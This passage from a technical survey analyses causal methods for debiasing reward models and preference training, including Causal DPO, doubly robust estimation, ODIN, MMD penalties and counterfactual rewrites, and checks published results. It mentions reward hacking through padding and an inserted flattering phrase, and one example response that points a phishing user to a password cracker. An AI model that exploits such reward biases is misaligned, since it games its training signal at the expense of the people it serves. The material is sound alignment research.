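With a total link between prompt type and judging criterion, accuracy on inconsistent cases was just below 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Causally motivated designs can make a reward model more robust when the training data includes some inconsistent cases. When it includes none, overlap fails, and the model has to extrapolate from helpful prompts to how someone judging helpfulness would treat a provocative one. This failure would not show up in accuracy on consistent cases.

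### Causal DPO

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to correct for such confounders within DPO. In their diagram, a context $u$ affects the prompt and the label, the prompt affects the two responses, and the responses affect the label. For HH-RLHF, the context is the annotator's objective. They also use Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has about 385,000 comparisons from Reddit with labels inferred from votes. For SHP, the context is one of 18 communities, such as AskAcademia, and it also affects the responses because community members write them.

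The backdoor formula for this diagram is

$$P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid do(x, y_1, y_2)\big) = \sum_u P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u)\,P(u)$$

Causal DPO inserts a context into the prompt, computes the DPO loss for the pair, repeats this with other contexts, and averages:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x, u_k)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x, u_k)}\right)$$

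For HH-RLHF, $K$ is 2, so every pair is trained under both objectives. For SHP, Le and colleagues sample four communities. All contexts get equal weight.

This loss does not implement the backdoor formula, because the formula averages probabilities and the loss averages their logarithms. The loss is therefore only a bound on the right quantity, as explained in the paper's appendix. The bound is exact when the preference is the same in every context, but then there is no confounding to remove.

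The bigger problem is that an annotator gives her label in one context, but the loss applies it in all of them. Suppose a prompt asks how to pick a lock, and the responses are clear instructions and a refusal. 90% of annotators judging helpfulness would choose the instructions, but only 20% of those judging harmlessness would. Prompts like this come mostly from the harmlessness task, so 90% of the labels do too. The instructions win 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%, or 27%, of recorded comparisons. The backdoor formula with equal weights on the two tasks gives 55%.

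Causal DPO would learn 27%. If $s_u$ is the model's predicted chance that the instructions win in context $u$, its expected loss in that context is

$$-0.27 \log s_u - 0.73 \log(1 - s_u)$$

This has its minimum at $s_u = 0.27$ for both objectives, because the same mixture of labels appears under each. Averaging over the objectives therefore gives the unadjusted rate of 27%. The published algorithm uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response from each record, so shuffling which annotator had which objective would not change its output.

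A correct version would insert only the context in which the annotator gave the label, then average the model's predictions over contexts. It would still need labels for similar prompts in each context. HH-RLHF has few of these, and every Reddit question belongs to a single community, so it would depend on the kind of extrapolation that barely beat guessing in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test. It's also doubtful that a developer wants the average, because a 55% preference for lock-picking instructions mixes two objectives that she may prefer to keep separate.

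Le and colleagues nevertheless report better results than ordinary DPO in most of their tests. Their comparison also includes β-DPO, a variant that adjusts the strength of the drift penalty during training. Reward accuracy in the table is how often the trained model's implicit score ranks a held-out pair correctly. The win rate is how often a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, acting as judge, prefers the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

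| Data and model | Accuracy: DPO | β-DPO | Causal DPO | Win rate: DPO | β-DPO | Causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 53.1% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
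| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 55.9% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

Every accuracy figure in the paper is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, the first row's rise from 0.5742 to 0.5820 means 149 pairs correct instead of 147. The sampling error on each figure is about 3 percentage points. The SHP gains of up to 15 pairs are harder to attribute to sampling error, and accuracy rose with all three models on both datasets.

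The win rates are less consistent. On HH-RLHF, the largest model did worse with Causal DPO than with either alternative, although Causal DPO came narrowly first under a second judge, OpenChat-3.5. The judges were also instructed to choose only the more helpful response, which covers at best half of the problem of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help with phishing, and the winning response, from Causal DPO, recommends finding a password cracker online. Such a win is not evidence that the method has balanced the two goals.

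The SHP gains probably come from something other than causal adjustment. Causal DPO trains on each pair under several versions of the prompt, which may work as data augmentation and make the model less sensitive to wording. Sampling two, four or six communities made little difference, with accuracy staying between 62.9% and 64.5%. Le and colleagues could test this explanation by inserting meaningless tags instead of community names. If the gains remained, the communities would not be their cause.

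Even a working adjustment for community would remove only part of a length effect. Some communities ask questions that need long answers and also vote for long answers, and averaging over communities would remove the correlation this creates between the two. But if padding wins votes within a single community, such as AskAcademia, the adjustment would not remove that effect.

### Weighting whole texts

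The weights can also apply to the texts themselves. Lin and colleagues work with single texts that each have a numerical rating, and want to know what average rating a new language model $f$ would earn. They estimate it as

$$\hat{V}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\,Y_i$$

where $P^f(X_i)$ is the probability that the new model writes text $X_i$, $P^R(X_i)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned that text to a reader, and $Y_i$ is her rating. Texts that the new model is more likely to write count for more. Training then changes $f$ to raise the estimate. These ratios can become extreme, because the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens. A model that makes each token of a 100-token text 5% more likely multiplies the weight by about 130.

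The doubly robust version adds an outcome model that predicts ratings, which makes the estimate less variable. In a randomised experiment the assignment probabilities are known, so the outcome model can be wrong without biasing the result. The model can even be fitted to observational data, where readers chose what to read.

Lin and colleagues tested this with a deliberately wrong outcome model. In their data, readers had seen short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. The researchers reversed the sign of every rating, so that a 60 became −60, and trained the outcome model on the reversed data. A method that relied on the outcome model alone, as standard reinforcement learning relies on a reward model, got significantly worse. The doubly robust method didn't get worse, because its weighting part still used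 the correct ratings. It improved, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The doubly robust method can do worse than simple weighting when its outcome model is poor. When all the ratings were correct, simple weighting beat it on the Hong Kong texts, apparently because the ratings were hard to predict and the outcome model mostly added noise. On a hate-speech dataset with easier judgements, the doubly robust method did slightly better. The experiments used assignment probabilities estimated by a language model because these worked better in practice, so the theoretical guarantee, which assumes known probabilities, doesn't strictly apply.

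Randomly assigning readers does not remove the effect of length. The Hong Kong texts contained two or three randomly chosen arguments, so longer texts usually had more arguments.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the idea to preference pairs. They estimate the chance that an answer from a new model $\pi$ beats one from the model that wrote the recorded responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, with $Z = 1$ if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, the estimate averages

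$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat{g}(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\big(Z - \hat{g}(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

over the dataset. The preference model $\hat{g}$ predicts the chance that its first response beats its second. The first term is therefore the predicted win rate of the new model's answers against the recorded ones. The second is a correction based on the error of $\hat{g}$ for the recorded pair. The estimate converges to the true win rate if either $\hat{g}$ or $\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is right. During training, Xu and colleagues cap the ratios to keep a few pairs from dominating.

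Doubly robust estimation is useful when the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, for instance because preferences are circular, or when the responses came from an undocumented mixture of models. But it estimates how often annotators would prefer the new model's answers. If they favour padded answers, even a perfect preference model will predict that preference, and training towards the estimate will encourage padding. Double robustness protects the estimate from errors in the models it relies on, but it doesn't show whether the annotators' preferences are worth following.

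### When a model did the judging

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label preference data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) develops versions of preference training that use additional human feedback to correct systematic differences between AI and human labels. The general approach, which Frauen and colleagues describe for evaluation, is to combine many AI judgements with a small, trusted sample of human ones.

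Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 80% of 10,000 pairs. Humans relabel a random 500 of them and prefer the longer response in 65%, while the judge's rate on those 500 is again 80%. The correction subtracts this 15-point difference from the judge's rate on the full sample, giving 65%. This reduces the preference for length even though the correction doesn't specifically target length. Any bias in the humans' own preference remains.

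### Clicks, copies and silence

Ordinary use produces far more feedback than annotators do, but users choose when to give it. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from voluntary votes, and people who preferred the longer response were twice as likely to vote. The analyst can correct for this by counting each win for the longer response as half a win. The accurate response's win rate then falls from 80% to 67% when it is longer and rises from 55% to 71% when it is shorter. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the bonus for accuracy stays at 0.79, but the bonus for length drops from 0.59 to −0.10, so the difference in voting rates would explain all of the apparent preference for length.

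Weighting on length alone would not have revealed this, because it leaves the odds within each group unchanged. The analyst needs to know how voting depends on the preference itself, which she can't learn from the recorded votes alone. She could ask a random sample of users for their preference and try hard to get an answer from all of them. Selection can also leave long text underrepresented, since annotators may skip especially difficult or lengthy examples, as Frauen and colleagues note.

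CausalRM, a method that Wang, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. It uses inverse propensity weights because users mostly react to responses they feel strongly about. It also models recording errors, such as accidental clicks. The arithmetic behind an error correction is simple if the error rate is known. When 10% of likes and 10% of dislikes are recorded the wrong way round, a true approval rate of 70% appears as 66%, and the analyst can work backwards. Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench after reinforcement learning. Both are safety tests, so they say little about length. (Confusingly, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives the name CausalRM to a different method, which does address length.)

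Some logs contain no negative feedback at all. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden events, liking the response and being inclined to act:

$$P(\text{copy} \mid x) = P(\text{likes} \mid x)\; P(\text{acts} \mid x)$$

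Here $x$ stands for the prompt and response together. The inclination to act varies between uses, since people copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy casual conversation. The ImplicitRM method trains one network for each factor. For every response that nobody copied, it estimates the probability that the user liked it but did nothing, disliked it but would have acted if they had liked it, or disliked it and would have done nothing either way. These probabilities serve as soft labels for the next round of training.

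A copy rate identifies only the product of two probabilities, the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. If users copy 20% of some kind of answer, they may like 80% of such answers and copy a quarter of those, or like 25% and copy four-fifths. An uncopied answer has a 75% chance of having pleased the user in the first case and a 6% chance in the second. The two networks enter ImplicitRM's formulas symmetrically, so they could exchange roles and fit the log equally well. The paper proves that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are already correct. Its experiments start from conventionally labelled datasets, including UltraFeedback, and simulate which likes go unrecorded. They therefore test the method only on the simulated patterns of missing feedback, and real users may leave likes unrecorded for other reasons.

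If users copy long reports more often than short replies, a developer worried about length cannot tell from the copy rate alone whether users like the reports better or copy them because people tend to paste reports into documents.

When the confounders are known and recorded, a developer can also subtract their estimated effect from the outcome before training. DeconfoundLM, from *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), does this for historical data that companies already hold. For example, if headlines get more clicks just for being on the front page, the method would remove that advantage first. It corrects only for confounders the developer has listed. In simulations, it scored over 16% higher on the training objective than methods that assume the outcome shouldn't depend on confounder-related features.

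### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable offers a way around a confounder that nobody has measured. It is something that changes the treatment, has no connection with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the medical chatbot's operator randomly sends half of all users to a model that writes technical answers more often. The share of technical answers rises from 20% to 40%, and the win rate against the stock reply falls from 50% to 49%. Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the treatment gives

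$$\frac{-1\text{ point}}{20\text{ points}} = -0.05$$

so a technical answer wins 5 points less often than a plain one would have, at least for the users whose answers changed. The operator never had to find out who was an expert. A small change in the treatment makes the division unstable, however, and with a difference of 2 points instead of 20, ordinary sampling noise would swamp the result.

Frauen and colleagues cite *Aligning as Debiasing*, a 2024 paper by Yu Xia and others, as an instrumental-variable framework for removing confounding during alignment. They mention it when discussing unobserved confounders, which weighting and doubly robust methods can't handle.

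An instrument for length is hard to defend. For example, a developer could add a hidden instruction to be brief to a random half of prompts. This would certainly change the length of the answers, and it would be unrelated to the annotators' expertise or tastes. But a model that has to be brief also leaves out steps, caveats and examples. These omissions affect the label separately from length, so the estimated effect of length would include their effect too. The instruction would be a valid instrument only if the model shortened its answers without removing anything that annotators value.

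## Training reward models to ignore chosen features

A developer can also try to stop a reward model from using length at all by adding a penalty to the training loss when its scores vary with length. The penalty requires no information about who judged a response or why. Many papers that propose such methods call the result a causal reward model. A useful test of that name is that the training should not change a reward model that already judges quality perfectly.

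### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal precisely. Let $X$ be a text, $Z$ a feature that should not affect the prediction, and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been with the feature set to $z$ and all else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

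A reward model that is invariant to padding gives an answer the same score with or without it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the same kind of invariance to a language model's answers. If only the demographic details in a prompt change, the model should give similar recommendations in a similar tone. Because open-ended answers are hard to compare, the paper compares their rewards. However, different advice can earn the same reward.

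Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can use them to check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a pattern that an invariant predictor must show in such data. The pattern depends on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text.

When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. The review's sentiment and the votes may also have a common cause. For example, books may attract both happier reviews and more generous voters. In that case, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of the feature:

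$$f(X) \perp Z$$

When the label is the star rating that a reviewer set out to explain, the label causes the text. The scores must then be independent of the feature among texts with the same label:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

This second condition also applies when the text causes the label but the feature is linked to the label only because of how the data were selected.

Veitch and colleagues enforce these conditions with a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between them. The unconditional penalty compares the scores of texts with and without the feature. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label.

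The two conditions generally conflict, so the wrong penalty can do harm. Veitch and colleagues showed this with Amazon reviews and BERT, an older language model. In one test, the model predicted each review's rating, and they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. With the conditional penalty, which suits this case, reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the unconditional penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In another test, where the model predicted whether a product was clothing and sentiment was the irrelevant feature, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

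A reward model that ignores a feature must satisfy the right independence condition, but satisfying it isn't enough. For example, scores can be independent of length across a whole dataset and still change when someone pads a particular answer.

### Which condition suits preference labels

Annotators read the responses before choosing between them, so the text causes the label, as it does with helpfulness votes. The unconditional penalty is appropriate if length and the label are linked by a common cause, and the conditional penalty is appropriate if they are linked by how the data were selected.

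Both conditions also assume that the aspects of the text that the feature does not affect are unrelated to it in the data. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation, and warn that the penalty discards too much information when it fails. It fails in the 1,000 pairs because accurate responses there are usually longer.

| | Share accurate among longer responses | Share accurate among shorter responses |
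|---|---|---|
| All responses | 80% | 20% |
| Chosen responses | 88% | 41% |
| Rejected responses | 59% | 12% |

A reward model that scores only accuracy, like the perfect one in the post-hoc calibration example, is counterfactually invariant to padding. But its average score is higher for longer responses in every row of the table, so either penalty would push training away from that model.

### One head for length and one for quality

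*ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to remove length during training. It gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, whose scores $q$ and $l$ add up to the full reward. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(q_w + l_w - q_l - l_l\big) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(q,\text{len})| - \rho(l,\text{len})\big) + \lambda_2\,|W_q W_l^\top|$$

where the subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses. The first term fits the labels. The other two do the same jobs as in ALBM, using the correlation $\rho$ to move length out of $q$ and into $l$, and keeping the weights of the two heads orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses $q$ alone.

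The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% when the chosen response was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when it was shorter. In a small study, eight students preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to answers of similar length from the baselines.

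*ODIN* does not claim to identify a causal effect, and its method would not recover one from the 1,000 pairs. Suppose all the longer responses have one length and all the shorter ones another. Together, the two heads would learn the usual bonuses of 0.79 for accuracy and 0.59 for length. But accurate responses are usually longer, so the quality head's scores can be uncorrelated with length only if that head also penalizes length, here by 0.37. The length head compensates with a bonus of 0.97. Once the developer discards the length head, the model gives the shorter of two equally accurate responses a 59% chance of being preferred.

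The correlation also mixes responses to different prompts, whereas a reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. A model could offset the overall correlation, and so reduce the penalty, by scoring every response lower on prompts that draw long answers. Its preference for length within each prompt would not change.

### Matching whole distributions

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. *Beyond Reward Hacking* applies the stricter MMD penalty to reward models. It sorts responses into bins by length or another feature and adds a penalty for each pair of bins whose scores have different distributions:

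$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The unconditional version pools all responses, while the conditional version treats chosen and rejected responses separately.

The clearest test concerned flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%.

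Veitch and colleagues' theory could explain the difference. The researchers chose where to put the phrase after they knew which response was correct, so the label caused the feature. Among chosen responses, those with the phrase are just as correct as those without it, so a perfect judge of correctness passes the conditional test. It fails the unconditional test because 80% of responses with the phrase are correct and only 20% of those without it are. Length in real preference data arises differently, so the conditional penalty's success with this phrase is weak evidence of how well it would handle length.

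For length, *Beyond Reward Hacking* reports higher win rates with both versions than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Reward models trained with stronger MMD penalties also ranked shorter answers higher. The paper presents this as a reduction in length bias, but a strong enough MMD penalty could create a bias towards short answers.

The conditional penalty does not always give the highest accuracy. In a sentiment test on film reviews, average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the irrelevant concept was 60.6% with the conditional penalty, 87.9% with the unconditional one and 74.4% with neither. On restaurant reviews, accuracy with the conditional penalty stayed above 97%.

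The paper acknowledges that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance. It justifies the conditional version on the practical ground that developers mainly care about generating chosen responses, rather than deriving it from the causal diagram. The penalty therefore achieves the method's causal goal only under assumptions that the paper does not establish for length.

### The cost of erasing a feature tied to quality

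When a feature is closely tied to quality, a penalty strong enough to make scores fully independent of it can also remove the quality signal. Suppose a reward model's only inputs are whether each of the 2,000 responses in the 1,000 pairs is accurate and whether it is the longer one. 80% of the longer responses are accurate, and 80% of the shorter ones are inaccurate. Unless all the scores are equal, they can have the same distribution at both lengths only if accurate long responses score the same as inaccurate short ones, and inaccurate long responses score the same as accurate short ones.

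But these are the responses that are compared in the pairs. Every comparison would be a tie, and the reward model would learn nothing usable about accuracy. The conditional penalty would also produce ties, because only a constant score satisfies it here. Real reward models have more information than this, and developers don't enforce the penalty completely, so the loss is usually partial.

ODIN's weaker condition still allows the accurate response to win every pair, but only if the reward model also penalizes length. Matching the distributions restricts this kind of hidden bias more, but it also restricts how much the reward can reflect quality.

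Even with perfect counterfactual examples, some useful information would be lost. As Veitch and colleagues explain, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting. Similarly, when longer responses have fuller content, a reward model that is invariant to length has to ignore that content. A developer who wants to keep the content has to define the feature as padding, which is much harder to measure than word count.

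### Splitting the representation

ODIN and the MMD penalty require the developer to name the feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid this. It takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response, $h$, and encodes it as two sets of numbers. The causal part, $z^c$, should contain what determines the reward, and the non-causal part, $z^{nc}$, should contain everything else. Only $z^c$ feeds into the reward. The training loss is

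$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc} + \lambda_3\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. The squared error requires the two parts together to reconstruct $h$, which prevents the encoder from discarding information freely. The last term uses an adversary, a small network trained to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$. The encoder learns to make those predictions fail, much as in the adversarial training for helpful and harmless objectives.

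The table compares the method with ODIN and the MMD penalty on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The mathematics columns show accuracy when length was the targeted feature. For the dialogue columns, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses.

| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar data | Mathematics, new data | Dialogue, familiar data | Dialogue, new data |
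|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| Factored | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The factored model's average reward also varied least across groups of correct mathematical answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD penalty. The model still responded to correctness. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, its reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. After reinforcement learning, language models trained with the factored reward solved 74.0% of familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward.

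These are good results, but the stated causal argument doesn't explain them. The adversary removes label-predicting information from $z^{nc}$. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, length predicts the label, so the adversary removes length from this non-causal part. The reconstruction term then encourages the encoder to keep length in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information in $z^c$ may counteract this, and removing that limit did lower accuracy, but the limit doesn't distinguish biased preferences from sound ones.

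The paper proves that its method would find the true causal part under two conditions. First, the data must come from several environments in which the irrelevant features vary in different ways, while the relation between quality and reward stays the same. Second, the learned $z^c$ must have the same distribution in every environment. A developer could try to meet these conditions by collecting data from several sources. But the published training procedure uses a single preference dataset with no environment labels, and no term in its loss enforces the second condition. The proof therefore does not apply to the procedure that produced the results.

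### Recovering the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a reward model should reward rather than what it should ignore. Its method, CARP, assumes that a response that addresses the prompt's intent contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt.

They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt, $x$, from features of each response, $u$. Whatever the four responses have in common should reflect the prompt, while quirks of style should average out. The decoder's error on a response is

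$$s = \|\hat{L}u + \hat{b} - x\|^2$$

where $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{b}$ are the decoder's fitted weights. A low error means that the response is on topic. Lu and colleagues then train the reward model with

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

The sum of $r$ and $ks$ has to fit the labels, so the learned reward is roughly the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

CARP raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the paper's version of RRM, which trains on extra pairs built from existing responses. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model chose a lengthened version of an answer over a shortened one only 24.6% of the time. CARP raised this to 48.0%, so in this test it corrected a bias *against* length. CARP also preferred an on-topic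 answer to a long one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%.

The decoder identified the original response over a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it identified the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error adds a signal independent of the labels. It also means that the error is of little use for judging which of two ordinary responses is better. Like matching on embeddings, the method can overlook a wrong fact, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward on-topic falsehoods.

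In their theory, Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that surface features are independent of the prompt and its intent. This is plausible for a stock phrase but not for length, because some questions need longer answers. If all four responses to a prompt are long, the decoder can use their shared length as a clue to the prompt. Refusals cause a different problem, since a good refusal may look off topic. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the training data. Even so, accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model.

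### Editing a finished reward model

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, avoid retraining altogether. They look for neurons, the individual units inside a reward model, whose activity rises or falls with a surface feature. They cover length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Whenever the model scores a response, they replace the activity of these neurons with its median over 500 examples from RewardBench. The difference between two responses becomes

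$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two responses with their prompt and $m^*$ holds the medians.

The table shows the results for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. The last two columns cover a Llama model trained with DPO on labels from each version of the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

| Correction | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter | Longer response preferred when labelling | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
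|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 41.1% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Local regression on length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 41.7% | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Neuron editing | 95.3% | 78.0% | 63.4% | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual trade-off between the first two columns. But with FsfairX, they edited only 0.085% of the neurons and barely changed the preference for length, so a trade-off had little chance to appear. The improvement in win rates must have come mostly from something other than removing length bias. The edit had more effect on a smaller reward model, GRM, where it covered 1.7% of neurons. The share of longer responses preferred fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the length-controlled win rate of the resulting Llama model rose from 37.5% to 41.9%.

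Shinoda and colleagues describe the edited score difference as a controlled direct effect. This is accurate for the reward model, because they hold part of its computation fixed. But they measure a text's effect on the model's score, which doesn't show how annotators would have judged the text at a different length. They also choose which neurons to hold fixed by correlation with length, so a neuron that responds to fuller content will look like a length neuron if fuller answers are longer. Holding that neuron fixed removes some of the quality signal, while neurons outside the selected group can still let length affect the score.

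## Rewriting responses to create the missing comparisons

Adjustment uses the comparisons that annotators made. In the 1,000 pairs, no two competing responses are equally accurate, so the 64% win rate for the longer of two equally good responses is a prediction from a fitted formula. A developer can instead create the missing pair by asking a language model to pad an answer, and then compare the padded and unpadded versions. An edit like this, meant to change only one feature, is called a counterfactual rewrite.

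Researchers can use rewrites to measure what a reward model rewards or to make new training pairs. Measurement only requires scoring the original and the rewrite with the model, so it needs no preference labels. For a training pair, the researcher must decide which version should win, so the result depends on where that label comes from.

### Measuring a reward model with double rewrites

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate how much a reward model's score would change if a response gained an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, and stayed the same in every other way:

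$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the response with and without the attribute.

The naive estimate is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. For example, the perfect reward model described earlier responds only to accuracy, but its naive length effect in the 1,000 pairs is 0.6 because the longer responses there are more often accurate.

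The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with an edited copy. A language model produces the copy from the response and an instruction such as "make it longer, but change nothing else". The two texts share a topic and most of their content, but only one has been rewritten. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos and tidies the formatting, whatever the instruction says, so the estimate includes the effect of these changes as well as the requested one.

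RATE removes this by rewriting twice. The rewriter first reverses the attribute, then reverses it back, and the comparison uses only the two rewritten texts. For a response $y$ that originally lacked the attribute, the difference is

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

and for one that originally had it,

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

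where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. Averaging these differences over the dataset gives the estimate. The two groups can also have quite different averages, since shortening long answers may not cost what lengthening short ones gains.

One of the paper's examples is a roughly written forum answer about first-person shooter games. It scored 0.117, its longer rewrite 0.155, and the version shortened again 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite, which compares the original with the longer version, but only 0.007 with a double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten versions. The appendix prints eight such length examples from the same forum dataset, and their average length effect is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double ones. Eight texts are too few to estimate anything, but they illustrate how much of an apparent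 length effect can come from tidying the text during the rewrite.

The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so that they cancel on average. The score must also be the sum of two parts, one that depends on those changes and one that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone. A reward model that gives long answers an extra point only when they contain no typos would violate the second assumption. Because the rewriter removes typos, RATE would report a length effect of one point, even for a dataset in which every answer had typos and length had no effect on the score.

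Testing the method requires an effect of known size. Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel, then estimated how beginning with a vowel affected scores from the FsfairX reward model. The true effect should be near zero. As they added typos to more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. A single rewrite would therefore attribute to the opening vowel a 2-point loss caused by the typos.

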